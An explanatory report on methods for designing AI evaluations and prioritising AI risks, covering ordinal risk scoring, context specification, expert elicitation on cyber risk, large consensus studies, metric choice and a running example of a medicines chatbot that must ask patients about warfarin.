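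People can reasonably merge the same list of concerns in different ways. Suppose the list includes "patient doesn't mention warfarin", "chatbot forgets the warfarin in a long conversation" and "leaflet is out of date". An engineer sees three faults that need three tests, while a pharmacist may see one risk, because each fault could end with the same patient bleeding. A workable rule is to merge two entries only if a single test would detect both. The three entries then stay separate, but the team can judge the severity of a bleed once and use that judgement for all three. When the team does merge entries, it should keep their original wording under the merged heading, as in a nominal group.

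### Why severity times likelihood can give the wrong order

Many teams score each risk from 1 to 5 for severity and for likelihood, then multiply the scores. These scores are ordinal, meaning they show which risk is worse but not by how much, so multiplying them can put risks in the wrong order. Risk priority numbers in failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA) have the same problem.

Suppose the team rates an event's likelihood as 2 if it happens to between 1 and 10 patients in 10,000, and as 3 if it happens to between 10 and 100. A severity of 3 means the patient has to see a doctor, and a 4 means a hospital stay. The figures are invented.

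| | Rash | Internal bleeding |
|---|---|---|
| Severity score | 3 | 4 |
| Likelihood score | 3 | 2 |
| Product | 9 | 8 |
| Patients affected in 10,000 | 20 | 8 |
| Days of illness for each | 2 | 30 |
| Total days of illness | 40 | 240 |

The rash ranks first, although bleeding causes six times as many days of illness. A bleed lasts 15 times as long as a rash, but its severity score is only a third higher. If the team had numbered the severity levels 1, 2, 4, 8 and 16, which preserves their order, the rash would have scored 12 and the bleeding 16. Bleeding would then rank first even though nothing about the patients had changed, so the team's priorities would depend on how someone numbered the scale.

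Multiplication makes sense when the numbers are real quantities, such as 8 patients and 30 days. *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (2026) recommends calculating risk as severity times likelihood, using calibrated probabilities, meaning ones that match how often things happen. However, the team then needs a common unit for harm, and pharmacists and engineers may not agree on how many days of rash are as bad as a death.

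*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a Delphi study of 272 experts, used probabilities instead of multiplying scores. For each risk, the experts estimated the probability of different levels of severity over five years, and each level came with a detailed description of the physical, financial and other harm involved. The medicines team could similarly estimate how many patients in 10,000 would see a doctor, go to hospital or die. The manager can then compare those numbers without assuming that they share a scale.

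The estimates will be uncertain, so the team should check whether the ranking of risks holds across the plausible range. If bleeding could affect anywhere from 1 to 30 patients in 10,000, it would cause between 30 and 900 days of illness and still outrank the rash over almost the whole range. If the estimates for two risks overlap more than that, the team may as well treat them as tied.

### From a concern to a construct

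Once the team has chosen its main risks, it has to decide what it wants to know about each. Matthew Holmes, Thiago Lacerda and Reva Schwartz describe a procedure for this, called context specification, in *Making AI Evaluation Deployment Relevant Through Context Specification* (March 2026). It starts with the concerns of people who will choose, use, oversee or be affected by an AI system, and ends with constructs that evaluators can observe where the system is deployed. Context specification is a kind of systematization, the step in Wallach and colleagues' framework that turns a broad idea into an explicit definition.

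The inputs are facts about the setting, including who has a stake in the system, what it is for, how else people might use it, the organisation's constraints and habits, its documents and logs, and any relevant regulations.

The team first collects people's concerns through interviews, workshops, surveys or document review, then groups and filters them into candidate constructs. Finally, it describes the linking mechanisms, the plausible routes from the system's behaviour to the outcomes people care about, and notes what evaluators could observe along the way. A language model can summarise policies and logs, but Holmes and colleagues think learning about incentives, time pressure and unofficial workarounds usually requires talking to the people involved.

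The main output is a Context Brief, which describes the stakeholders, the workflow and its decision points, the constraints, the linking mechanisms and the remaining uncertainties. It also states which evidence evaluators can get from tests on a computer and which requires watching people use the system. Its item-construct-indicator mapping links each concern (the item) to a construct, and the construct to something observable (the indicator). The evaluators choose the final metrics later.

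Holmes and colleagues illustrate the method with a hypothetical publicly owned rail operator with 1,000 employees. It has to recruit Rail Operations Controllers, who do safety-critical work, in 20 regions. It plans to use software that ranks applicants and predicts their success in the job, plus a chatbot that answers HR staff's questions about applicants. One item is whether employees rely on the tool too much and lose critical skills, which corresponds to the construct of over-reliance. Other items lead to the constructs of productivity, accountability, and fairness and equity.

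In the linking mechanism for over-reliance, HR screeners have many applications and little time, so they come to trust whoever the software puts at the top. The chatbot's summary may also colour their view of a candidate. So evaluators would want to know how often screeners override the ranking, in which direction, and whether they read the summary before the application. The brief also lists as uncertain whether anyone records the overrides. If nobody does, the operator can't count them until it changes the software or sends someone to watch.

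The case illustrates the method but doesn't test it, and Holmes and colleagues acknowledge that it can't replace observations of a real organisation. They call for trials under real limits on time, staff and budget. The case also involves no open conflict between stakeholders, so it offers little help to a team whose members want different constructs. Such a team could use a nominal group to choose among the constructs.

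This example has two problems that a real team should watch for. First, the table that maps items to constructs gives only labels, such as "Over-reliance", with no definitions or indicators. An HR screener and a hiring manager could both approve that label while disagreeing about when trust in the software becomes excessive. Second, the sample brief names only HR screeners, the hiring manager and an operations representative as stakeholders, although the list of example outputs includes applicants among the affected groups. Fairness is one of the four constructs, but none of the brief's open questions is directly about which applicants lose out. A longer brief might correct this, but a team should still compare its final document with the original concerns.

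### From a construct to something people can observe

*CIRCLE* (Schwartz, Westling and colleagues, 2027) makes context specification the first of six stages in a complete evaluation. Each stage produces a document for the next. The running example is a school considering a chatbot for teachers and students.

| Stage | Document | What happens in the school example |
|---|---|---|
| Contextualize | Context Brief | School leaders, teachers and the community express concern that people will defer to the chatbot |
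| Identify | Evaluation Design Plan | Evaluators narrow this to changes in how people review content and make decisions |
| Represent | Evaluation Execution Plan | Teachers from different schools, with different experience of AI, take part in trials |
| Compare | Findings Synthesis Report | Evaluators analyse how often teachers check AI-written quizzes for the required learning outcomes |
| Learn | Stakeholder Insights Brief | Teachers and other stakeholders discuss what the results mean for them |
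| Extend | Continuous Monitoring Plan | Schools track reliance and learning over time |

How often teachers check quizzes is easy to count but hard to interpret. A teacher who stops checking may be relying too much on the chatbot, or may have learned from 50 good quizzes that checking is a waste of time. Rismani and colleagues' review of 791 measures describes acceptance rates, which record how often users follow an AI system's suggestions. These have the same problem, because accepting good advice isn't over-reliance. The evaluators could instead plant errors in some of the trial quizzes and count how many the teachers catch. That comes closer to measuring over-reliance, although teachers who know they are in a trial may check more carefully than usual.

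CIRCLE lists finalised metrics and scoring tools among the outputs of its fourth stage, after the trials in the third. Some planning happens earlier, but a team that leaves the final choice until it has seen the data can pick whichever metric favours its product. The medicines team should write down its metric and criterion before it sees the data, as researchers do when they preregister a study.

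Schwartz and colleagues admit that CIRCLE is slower and more expensive than automated benchmarks, and that many individual teams may be unable to sustain it. Their school example, like the rail operator, is only an illustration, so it can't show whether the extra work leads to better decisions. A small team could still trace every metric back to a named construct and a stakeholder's concern.

The people who score the data also need to know what counts as an instance of the construct. In November 2024, NIST asked participants in a workshop for its ARIA programme (Assessing Risks and Impacts of AI) to find examples that would help annotators decide what counts when they label dialogues with an AI system.

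Participants worked in small groups. Each group chose people to look after the information on annotation categories, scenarios and terminology, someone to fill in a template and someone to present the results. The group then read sample dialogues from early tests of three scenarios, in which testers had tried to provoke bad behaviour, and looked for exemplars of each annotation category. If participants didn't like anything in the dialogues, they could write or generate an exemplar. The template was for exemplars chosen by consensus, but NIST told groups that disagreed to list all the exemplars with their reasoning.

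Recording every proposed example preserves information that would be lost if the team voted for just one. Suppose the medicines team needs an example of "unsafe advice". An engineer picks a conversation in which the chatbot gives ten times the right dose, while a pharmacist picks the warfarin conversation, in which every statement is true. If the team keeps only the engineer's example, annotators may look for false statements and pass the warfarin answer. With both examples and the reasons for choosing them, annotators can see that whether advice is unsafe depends on the patient as well as the text.

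Exemplars can also contradict each other. If one person offers the warfarin conversation as an example of unsafe advice and another as an example of acceptable advice, annotators can't follow both. The workshop instructions don't include a way to resolve this, so someone has to settle it before scoring begins. The exercise collected material but didn't test whether exemplars make annotators more consistent. The medicines team could check that by giving two people the same 20 conversations and discussing the ones they label differently.

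### Where the criterion comes from

Rismani and colleagues found an explicit criterion for only 213 of the 791 measures (26.9%), and few of the sources discussed what threshold would be appropriate. Most of the criteria concerned fairness, such as the rule of thumb that a disadvantaged group's selection rate should be at least 80% of the most advantaged group's. They also found no case in which researchers had traced a measurement of a single component, such as the model, to harm that users experienced, and without that connection it is hard to defend one threshold over another.

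The medicines team can derive a criterion by putting numbers on its linking mechanism. Suppose 100,000 patients ask the chatbot about painkillers. 1,000 of them take warfarin, and 700 of those don't mention it. If the chatbot doesn't ask about other medicines, half of those 700 will take ibuprofen, and 1 in 50 of those who do will have a serious bleed. A chatbot that never asked would therefore cause 700 × 0.5 × 0.02 = 7 serious bleeds.

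Suppose the manager decides that the company can accept at most one serious bleed. If asking always prevents the harm, the chatbot can fail to ask in at most one conversation in seven, so the criterion is that it must ask in at least 86% of them. But if 1 in 10 of the patients who take ibuprofen would have a serious bleed, a chatbot that never asked would cause 35, and the criterion would rise to 97%.

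This calculation separates a question of values (how many bleeds the company can accept) from a question of fact (how many patients will bleed). An engineer who wants 86% and a pharmacist who wants 97% may have the same values but different estimates of the danger of ibuprofen.

### From benchmark scores to real-world harm

Researchers at SaferAI (an AI risk organisation) and elsewhere have tried to link benchmark scores to cyberattacks in a similar way. They can't observe how much damage criminals would do with a future model, so they fill the gaps with expert estimates.

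For *Mapping AI Benchmark Data to Quantitative Risk Estimates Through Expert Elicitation*, Murray, Papadatos and colleagues (2025) ran a two-hour online pilot using the IDEA protocol. They asked cybersecurity experts how likely a criminal group was to create working malware with the help of a language model, given a 25% chance without one. The experts saw five tasks of increasing difficulty from Cybench, a set of 40 hacking exercises, and for each had to assume it was the hardest the model could solve. They had seven and a half minutes to read the material and make a first estimate, five minutes to discuss it and two and a half to revise it.

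The researchers invited 20 experts, and nine attended. Two left after an hour, and the researchers excluded two more who had misunderstood the question. That left five people's answers for the hardest task. The final estimates in one discussion group were 70%, 70% and 75%, while both members of the other group gave 38%. The mean is about 58%, which is not close to anyone's estimate.

Members of the first group argued that many criminals have limited technical skills, so a model that could solve such difficult exercises would help them a lot. Members of the second argued that the exercises are isolated puzzles, whereas real malware development involves many connected problems. One member of the second group wrote that the discussion had shifted their focus from the task's difficulty to how well it represented a real network. The agreement within each group may therefore partly reflect who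 happened to be in it. If the two groups had met before the final estimates, they could at least have heard each other's arguments.

Murray and colleagues point out that adding more exercises of the same kind wouldn't help, because the groups disagreed about what the benchmark results imply about real attacks. They recommend more direct evidence, such as uplift studies, which compare what people can do with and without a model. The medicines team has the same choice between writing more exam questions and watching volunteers use the chatbot.

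*Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025) extended the approach to nine complete scenarios, from phishing by amateurs to espionage by states. Each scenario combines the number of attackers, how often they attack, their chance of success and the damage they cause. The companion paper, *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025), describes the method, in which experts again follow the IDEA protocol.

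The researchers approached 43 experts, and the nine who took part covered only one scenario, ransomware attacks on small companies. That scenario had ten factors with five benchmark tasks each, so each expert would have had to make 50 estimates per round. To reduce the work, the researchers skipped factors on which attackers already had at least an 85% chance of success. For the other eight scenarios, they used Claude Sonnet 4.5, prompted to act as five different experts, and one human expert checked for implausible values.

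The nine experts' answers varied much more for quantities, such as the number of attackers or the damage, than for probabilities. Part of the reason may be that a probability can't exceed 100%, while the number of attackers has no upper limit. The spread for quantities also grew with the difficulty of the benchmark task. Some answers were odd. One expert's estimate for the number of attackers with AI was a third of the baseline without it, and another expert gave the same answer for all five tasks.

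On the ransomware scenario, the simulated experts' probabilities were within 6% of the human experts' on average, but their estimates of quantities were up to 70% lower. These differences carried through to the total, so the increase in risk implied by the human estimates could be more than ten times as large. Murray and colleagues advise against using the exact numbers for decisions, which seems right when the result depends so heavily on who supplies the estimates.

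In *Scalable Delphi*, Lorenz and Fritz (2026) repeated both expert studies with panels of language models, which agreed with the human experts on most quantities. They traced a systematic gap in the ransomware estimates to an ambiguous question, reworded it, ran the panels again and got consistent answers. The medicines team could make a similar mistake by asking how many patients will take ibuprofen without saying whether it means all patients on warfarin or only those the chatbot failed to ask. Trying a question on a language model is an easy way to find such ambiguities before taking up the experts' time.

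The model panels' estimates are harder to trust as measures of harm. The models used other agents' results on the same cybersecurity benchmarks to predict AI agents' success rates, and they did this well, with correlations of 0.91 to 0.98 for the two strongest models. That doesn't show they can predict what criminals will do. Fritz also worked on the December 2025 study, so the comparison isn't fully independent.

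A commenter on *Quantitative AI risk assessment*, a post on the forum LessWrong, guesses that asking experts directly about the overall harm would be more accurate than modeling each step. Small errors can accumulate across steps. If an attack has five steps and experts put the chance of success at 90% for each when it is really 80%, their estimate for the whole attack will be 59% instead of 33%. But estimating each step separately lets experts see which step they disagree about, which they may not be able to tell from their totals.

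The field hasn't settled on a method. The EU's code of practice asks developers of the most advanced models to use "state of the art" risk modelling, but Jackson, Raman and colleagues (2026) write in *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* that there is no consensus on what that is. Their paper reports on a workshop with 22 experts, organised by a group that includes several SaferAI researchers.

A rough model can still help a team decide what to measure next. In the warfarin example, raising the share of patients who follow the advice from 50% to 80% moves the criterion from 86% to 91%. Raising the chance of a serious bleed from 1 in 50 to 1 in 10 moves it from 86% to 97%. If both ranges are realistic, the pharmacists should look for better data on bleeding before the team writes another 200 questions for the chatbot.

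## What have large consensus studies on AI evaluation and AI risk found?

A small team could save time by reusing what larger panels have already agreed on. Since late 2025, several expert groups have tried to agree on which AI risks matter most or how to run evaluations, and a medical imaging consortium had earlier agreed on how to choose metrics. These groups agreed on much general advice but found it harder to settle details that cost money or expose someone's product to scrutiny. None of them tested whether following the advice improves evaluations.

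### What worried 272 experts

The largest of these studies is *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, a three-round Delphi study that Alexander Saeri and colleagues ran in late 2025. The experts started with an existing list of 24 risk categories. Peter Slattery, one of the researchers, and others had previously sorted most of the 1,725 risks in 74 published frameworks into these categories. The experts judged how likely and severe each harm was, who was vulnerable to it and who should deal with it.

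The experts considered a "business as usual" future, in which organisations and governments continue as they are without new safeguards against AI risks, and one in which they adopt "pragmatic mitigations". Under business as usual, the experts gave the highest severity ratings to dangerous capabilities (abilities such as deception or weapons design that could cause mass harm), competitive dynamics (a race in which developers or states release unsafe systems), weapons and cyberattacks, the centralisation of power, and false information. They put the chance of a catastrophe by late 2030 at 10% or more for 18 of the 24 risks. With mitigations, the chance stayed above 10% for only five risks, but above 5% for all 24.

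The experts gave competitive dynamics a 16.6% chance of catastrophe under business as usual, but it isn't among those five, so they seem to think fairly modest measures could make a race less dangerous. Environmental harm, and inequality and unemployment, are among the five, although neither made the top five for severity.

The severity scale runs from 1 (negligible) to 5 (catastrophic) and covers ten areas of harm. For deaths and money, the paper summarises its upper levels like this:

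| Level | Physical harm | Financial loss |
|---|---|---|
| Substantial | 1 to 99 casualties | $1 million to $100 million |
| Severe | Up to 1 million deaths | $100 million to $10 billion |
| Catastrophic | More than 1 million deaths | More than $100 billion |

In this summary, a loss of $50 billion falls between two levels, so an expert who had such a loss in mind would have to round up or down. The "severe" level is also very wide, covering both a disaster that kills 200 people and one that kills 900,000. The scale suits questions about the whole world, but the medicines team couldn't use it to rank its own risks, because serious bleeds in one patient or in 99 would both count as "substantial".

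Two risks can have the same average severity but different chances of being catastrophic. Dangerous capabilities and competitive dynamics both average 3.49, but the experts gave dangerous capabilities a 21.5% chance of being catastrophic, about five points more than competitive dynamics. The 95% confidence intervals (16.9% to 26.4%, and 12.0% to 21.6%) overlap so much that this difference may be noise, but much larger differences are possible between risks with the same average. A risk with equal chances of being negligible or catastrophic would average 3, and so would a risk certain to fall on the middle level. Someone deciding what to test first would probably treat those two risks differently.

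### How definitions limit agreement

Some of the 24 categories overlap. The researchers put a harm under weapons and cyberattacks if it requires a human to use AI as a weapon, and under dangerous capabilities if it could equally come from misuse, an accident or a system that pursues the wrong goals. They admit that an AI helping somebody make a bioweapon plausibly belongs in both. One expert might therefore count the same attack under both categories while another counts it once, and their ratings would differ even though they expect the same thing to happen.

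Overlap also means that the percentages can't simply be combined. If 18 risks each had a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe and were independent, the chance of at least one catastrophe would be 1 − 0.9¹⁸, or 85%. If they were mostly different descriptions of the same few events, that chance could be close to the highest single figure in the study, 21.5%. The ratings of separate risks are consistent with both cases, so the panel would have to estimate the overall danger directly.

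The scale also equates different kinds of harm. Read literally, it treats 1 million deaths and a loss of $100 billion as equally bad, or $100,000 per death. Governments that put a price on safety measures usually value preventing a death at millions of dollars. An expert who thinks mainly about money will therefore call a much less severe harm "catastrophic" than one who thinks about lives. The researchers acknowledge that experts may have concentrated on one area of harm because it was easy to quantify, and that the levels may not be equivalent across areas. For example, they say a permanent authoritarian regime might be closer in severity to 100 million deaths than to 1 million.

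The clearest problem with definitions involved AI welfare, the possibility that people could harm AI systems. None of the survey's ten areas of harm covered it. Experts had to "use the Human/Civil Rights column and adjust for AI systems where appropriate", which they found hard. An expert who doubts that a language model can suffer might have chosen a number in the middle, and so might an expert who is sure it can but doesn't know how to compare its suffering with a violation of human rights. Several experts said their ratings reflected uncertainty about the framing, not a judgement of how important the risk was.

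The researchers left AI welfare out of their main chart, but the claim that all 24 risks exceed 5% appears to include it. Another round of feedback wouldn't have helped, because the experts had no shared description of the harm. The survey could have asked first whether AI systems can be harmed, and then how severe the harm would be if they can.

The published summaries reach more readers than these qualifications do. The first takeaway on MIT's web page about the study is that many risks could have catastrophic outcomes. According to a footnote in the paper, the percentages summarise what experts believe and are not calibrated frequencies. The footnote adds that 10% is only a reference level for comparing risks, and that small changes in the scale could move a risk across it. The "18 of 24" figure is therefore less reliable than it looks, even if every expert answered carefully.

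The researchers hoped that the three rounds would remove disagreement caused by misread definitions and leave real disagreement visible. The total of 272 doesn't show whether that happened, or how much the rounds changed anyone's mind. But the researchers have put their data online, so others can compare individual ratings between rounds and look for bias from drop-outs.

Because the estimates cover five years, some of them can be checked in late 2030. People will know by then whether an event killed more than a million people, though they may still disagree about whether AI caused it. Until then, the study is good evidence of what a large group of specialists feared in 2025, but weak evidence of how likely those things are.

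### Evals Consensus

The Evals Consensus initiative tries to establish what evaluators ought to do. AI Evaluation Digest's *2026 February "AI Evaluation" Digest* (2026), an issue of a monthly newsletter, reports that it launched as a Delphi consultation with a preregistered protocol. It sought participants from governance, policy, academia, industry and evaluation practice, and anyone could nominate themselves. By June, according to AI Evaluation Digest's *2026 June "AI Evaluation" Digest* (2026), it had published its first guidance, after the Delphi study and a public consultation. The guidance recommends shared practices for constructing, documenting, maintaining, using and reporting evaluations. Individuals and organisations in many countries signed an accompanying statement.

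According to a secondhand account, 121 people from four stakeholder groups took part in two rounds and reached consensus on 27 of 32 candidate practices. These figures are provisional until someone checks them against the initiative's own results and its log of departures from the protocol.

If the figures are right, 84% of the practices passed. How impressive that is depends on where the candidate practices came from. *Evaluation Cards* (Ghosh, Reuel and colleagues, 2026) describes a systematic review that was also meant to supply material for a Delphi study on evaluation standards. That Delphi study is probably this one, because co-author Andrea Loehr lists Evals Consensus as an affiliation. Another co-author, David Manheim, is the project's head of methodology, according to *Why AI Evaluations Are Broken and How to Fix Them* (Future of Life Institute Podcast).

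The reviewers began with 748 papers, kept the 52 that proposed evaluation practices, frameworks or reporting standards, and extracted 730 recommendations. Two people coded the recommendations and agreed closely, with kappas between 0.865 and 0.895 for the simpler categories. The reviewers then grouped the items into five stages:

| Stage | Some of the items | What the medicines team might do |
|---|---|---|
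| Design | Goals and constructs; preregistration; validity | Write down what "safe use" means and what result would stop the release |
| Before execution | Scoring; pilots and baselines; contamination | Try 20 questions first, and check that the model hasn't seen the answers in training |
| Execution | Logs of each run; changes along the way | Record the model version, its settings and every altered prompt |
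| Lifecycle | Access to data; later use and maintenance | Decide who will update the questions when the leaflets change |
| Reporting and publication | Transparency; replication | Give another team enough detail to repeat the test |

Few people would object to any of these practices in principle. A practice drawn from such a review already has at least one published advocate, and people who volunteer for a study of evaluation practice presumably care about doing it properly, so a high pass rate is to be expected. The few practices that fail are more informative, because they show where people with broadly similar goals still disagree.

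A pooled result can also hide one group's objections, as in the medicines team's vote on the exam benchmark. If 20 of the 121 participants worked for AI developers and only those 20 rejected a rule that outsiders must be able to repeat every test, the rule could pass with 83% support even though the companies that run the tests would not intend to follow it.

### Agreed practice and actual practice

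Ghosh and colleagues also built a tool that shows how far published results follow the advice. It combines existing databases and covers 5,816 models, 635 benchmarks and about 102,000 reported results. For 96.5% of the combinations of model, benchmark and metric, the report lacked at least one basic detail needed to reproduce the result, such as the settings used to generate the answers. When a developer and an outside party both reported on the same thing, the outside parties filled in 16.6% of the fields for these details and the developers filled in none.

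For the typical benchmark, the databases held only 10.7% of the documentation that the researchers looked for. Some of this gap may come from the tool, which extracts information automatically and could miss details that a developer put in an appendix no database had picked up. But a reader who wants to compare two models would also have trouble finding those details.

Outside checks are also rare, as 98.2% of model-benchmark pairs had results from only one party. Where several organisations had reported on the same metric, their scores differed by more than the researchers' 5% threshold in 51.9% of cases. A team that relies on one published score therefore has little idea whether another evaluator would get the same result.

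The evaluators in the databases and the experts on the panels are mostly different people, so these figures don't prove that people endorse practices they have no intention of following. Effort is an obvious part of the explanation, since recording a model's settings takes minutes, but repeating somebody else's evaluation can take weeks and earns little credit. Ghosh and colleagues let evaluators skip some fields in their reporting tool and omitted decisions that rarely leave a public trace, such as pilot runs, because long forms had put people off earlier tools. That makes the tool easier to adopt, but it also means that some of the most important choices, made before the first test, go unrecorded.

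Not every evaluation needs every practice. AI Evaluation Digest summarises an article in *Science* by experts from the EU AI Office and elsewhere, who argue that an evaluation should be suitable and necessary for its purpose, and that its burden should be proportionate to its usefulness. The medicines team could apply this to each practice separately. It may not be able to have the whole volunteer trial repeated independently, but it could still ask an outside pharmacist to mark 30 of the same conversations.

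### What governments agreed, and what they left open

NAAIMES, the network of public testing bodies, began in November 2024 as the International Network of AI Safety Institutes. It has since shifted its focus to the science of evaluation, according to the UK AI Security Institute's *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations*. NIST's *International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation, and Science Publishes Consensus Areas* describes the network's February 2026 publication as a list of key practices and open questions for automated evaluations.

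The members agreed that evaluators should set clear objectives and be transparent. They left open which evaluations should have priority, how much evaluators should disclose, whether reports should follow a common template, and how to test a whole system rather than the model inside it. Everyone on the medicines team would support transparency too, but they would probably disagree about publishing the conversations in which the chatbot gave dangerous advice. The pharmacists might want other hospitals to see them, the manager would worry about competitors and journalists seeing them, and an engineer might worry that the examples would show people how to provoke the same failure.

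Some members have since offered their own answers to questions that the network as a whole hadn't settled. In *What information should AI evaluators share?*, the Canadian AI Safety Institute points out that developers, outside evaluators, government agencies and independent researchers have different positions and interests, so their norms of disclosure inevitably differ. It then proposes general principles for all of them. The Singapore institute wrote about testing whole systems, in a post that the UK AI Security Institute summarises. The post covers finding the relevant risks, building realistic test environments, and choosing metrics that reflect how a system reaches a result as well as the result itself.

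In July 2026 the network published its first best-practice document. NAAIMES recommends defining objectives first, then selecting evaluations, and only then setting the test protocol and running experiments that bring out a model's full abilities. A team that starts by downloading a dataset reverses this order. The advice is sensible, but it doesn't help eight engineers and two pharmacists whose objectives conflict.

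The Center for Global Development, a research organisation that works on poverty and development, ran a smaller exercise in December 2025, when it brought together 30 experts for two days to discuss evaluations of products built on generative AI. They came from computer science, psychology, economics, gender studies and project management, and from richer and poorer countries. The aims were to agree on a common vocabulary, produce a playbook for carrying out evaluations, and set a basic standard for organisations to meet.

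A basic standard, or minimum viable evaluation, could matter more to a small charity than a long list of ideal practices, because the charity might otherwise not evaluate at all. But funders and managers might start to treat the minimum as sufficient. The group also discussed effects on subgroups, which a low-cost evaluation can miss. For example, a tutoring chatbot could raise a school's average score while lowering the scores of pupils who have to share a phone.

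### Metrics Reloaded

Researchers who use AI to analyse medical images had already taken on the narrower problem of choosing metrics for their own field. They were worried that the metrics researchers chose often didn't reflect what doctors needed to know. *Metrics Reloaded*, published by Lena Maier-Hein, Annika Reinke and colleagues in 2024, gives a procedure for matching metrics to problems rather than recommending a single metric. A large international consortium developed the procedure through a multistage Delphi process that combined workshops with surveys.

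The user first decides whether the task is to classify a whole image, find objects in it, label every pixel, or outline each separate object. The user then completes a "problem fingerprint", a structured description of the clinical interest, the structures in the image, the dataset and the algorithm's output. The framework uses these answers to guide the user to suitable metrics and warn about pitfalls.

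One common metric for outlines is the Dice score, which measures how far the algorithm's outline A overlaps with the correct one B:

Dice = 2 × (pixels in both A and B) / (pixels in A + pixels in B)

The Dice score penalises the same error more heavily on small structures. An algorithm that misses four pixels scores 0.9998 on a tumour of 10,000 pixels but 0.67 on a lesion of eight, where the error might be only a slightly different reading of a blurred edge. Users whose fingerprint records tiny structures should therefore be wary of the Dice score. If the doctor mainly wants to know how many lesions the algorithm found, the task is finding objects, and an outline metric doesn't measure that.

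The medicines team could write its own fingerprint. One useful entry would be how common unsafe answers are in the test compared with real use. Suppose the team buys software that flags 90% of unsafe answers and wrongly flags 10% of safe ones. In a test set where half the answers are unsafe, 90% of the flags are correct. If only 1% of answers are unsafe in real use, then out of 10,000 answers the software correctly flags 90 and wrongly flags 990, so only about 8% of the flags are correct. The pharmacists who have to check the flags will soon stop checking them. Other entries might record whether some errors are much worse than others, and whether experts agree on the right answer.

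Unlike a list of good practices, this approach lets two people who disagree about a metric look for the entry in the fingerprint that they filled in differently. It works best when people can agree on a correct answer, as they usually can, at least roughly, about the outline of a tumour. It is harder to agree on whether a chatbot's advice was safe, because that depends on a patient the annotators have never met. The consortium showed how the framework applies to a range of biomedical problems, but did not compare teams that used it with teams that didn't.

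### Who was on the panels

The people on these panels mostly study, build, test or regulate AI. The experts in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* judged that AI users and the general public were the most vulnerable to AI risks, and that the developers of general-purpose AI and governance bodies were the most responsible for dealing with them. Because the study recruited its panel for expertise in AI, the people the experts considered most vulnerable had little say in the ranking. They might have ranked the risks differently. For example, someone who has lost a job to software may rank unemployment above bioweapons, and that might be the right order for the risks they personally face over the next five years.

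Specialists know more about cyberattacks than members of the public do, which is a fair reason to rely on them for the probabilities the survey asked for. It is a much less convincing reason to rely on them for severity, because rating severity on this scale means comparing deaths with lost money and lost rights, and expertise in AI gives nobody special authority over that comparison.

It is harder to tell how panellists' interests affected the results. The researchers say that some panellists may hold positions in organisations with a commercial or policy interest in AI. Answers were collected anonymously and reported only in aggregate, which limits any individual's influence but can't remove a bias that many panellists share. People who work on catastrophic risks may have good reasons to think such risks are large, but they may also have chosen that work because they already thought so.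 The Commonwealth Bank of Australia paid for the study and reviewed its design, though the researchers report that it had no influence on the data or the analysis. The study identified finance as one of the three most vulnerable sectors, along with information and national security.

Evals Consensus used open recruitment, which lets in people the organisers don't know but favours those with spare time and strong opinions. An evaluator at a small company with a launch next week is unlikely to volunteer, even though the guidance is partly meant for evaluators like this.

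Some of the same people also took part in several of these projects. David Manheim co-wrote the 272-expert study, many of whose authors were panellists, and he also appears in *Evaluation Cards* and Evals Consensus. Reva Schwartz, who helped develop context specification, also co-wrote the study. This overlap is normal in a young field, and experienced people are useful on a panel. But if two of these projects reach the same conclusion, it may partly be because they asked some of the same people.

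The medicines team can adopt the general practices from these panels with little change. The team would be unwise to adopt the ranking of risks, or to assume that a list of practices backed by 121 people reflects what patients want to know. To find that out, the team would have to ask people who take warfarin, which none of the panels described here did.

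## How does agreeing on an evaluation differ from ordinary design work?

The meetings can look almost the same, but the main difference is in how safely the team can change its decisions afterwards. A design team can keep changing its product as it sees how people react, while an evaluation team that changes its test after seeing the results may end up with one that its product was bound to pass. Evaluators therefore have more reason to settle their decisions in advance and to keep some distance from the people who built the system. Researchers disagree about how much a team can settle in advance, because people often discover what they care about only when they start reading outputs.

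### One workshop, two questions

*Aligning around design goals*, a guide on the US government's website digital.gov, describes a three- to four-hour workshop called a design studio. It involves six to 12 people, who may include users and other stakeholders as well as the project team. The organisers send them the relevant research and a design prompt beforehand. Each person sketches an idea alone for 15 to 20 minutes, then presents it for criticism in a group of three. Each group then combines the best parts of its members' sketches into a new design and shows it to everyone. Afterwards, the organisers note where people consistently agreed or disagreed, and use both to plan further research.

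Suppose the medicines team holds a design studio on Monday to improve its chatbot and another on Tuesday to design an evaluation of the chatbot.

| Step | Monday: the chatbot | Tuesday: its evaluation |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt | How should the chatbot find out what other medicines a patient takes? | How will we know whether it asks often enough? |
| Three sketches | A form before the chat; a question before any dose; a button that calls a pharmacist | 50 test questions that don't mention warfarin; a trial with volunteers; a review of the pilot conversations |
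| One criticism | Patients will skip the form | Volunteers may be more careful than patients |
| Combined design | The chatbot asks before giving a dose, and shows the button if the patient isn't sure | The test questions first, then a small trial |
| Output | A drawing that engineers can build from | A plan for testing the claim that the chatbot asks in enough conversations |

The format works on both days until the team has to decide what "enough" means. Two criteria are harder to combine than a question and a button, which can go on the same screen. The team's two estimates of the danger of ibuprofen, 1 serious bleed in 50 patients and 1 in 10, led to criteria of 86% and 97%. Averaging the criteria gives 91.5%, which would be right only if about 1 patient in 30 had a serious bleed, a rate nobody had estimated.

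The outputs also fail in different ways. The design has worked if patients like the button, even for a reason nobody foresaw. But if the chatbot passes only because the test questions happened to mention warfarin, the team has no support for its claim, even if the chatbot is safe.

### Mistakes that nobody complains about

If patients can't find a button, some will complain, and the engineers can move it. Patients never see an evaluation's test questions, so they can't complain about those.

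A measurement can change without anyone noticing. Chen, Zheng and Zhu (2026), in *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier*, studied Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare answers from two anonymous language models and can vote that both are bad. They analysed 1,260,967 votes from May 2023 to August 2024 on pairs of models whose versions had not changed. For the same pair, the share of "both are bad" votes rose by 1.71 percentage points a month. Individual voters also became harsher, so a change in who was voting doesn't fully explain the rise.

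Across the whole site, this share was 19.4% in the first month and 20.6% in the last. The models had improved much more than somebody tracking only that figure would have concluded, because the voters' standards had risen too. Chen and colleagues estimate that a typical model from August 2024 would score about 78% against one from May 2023.

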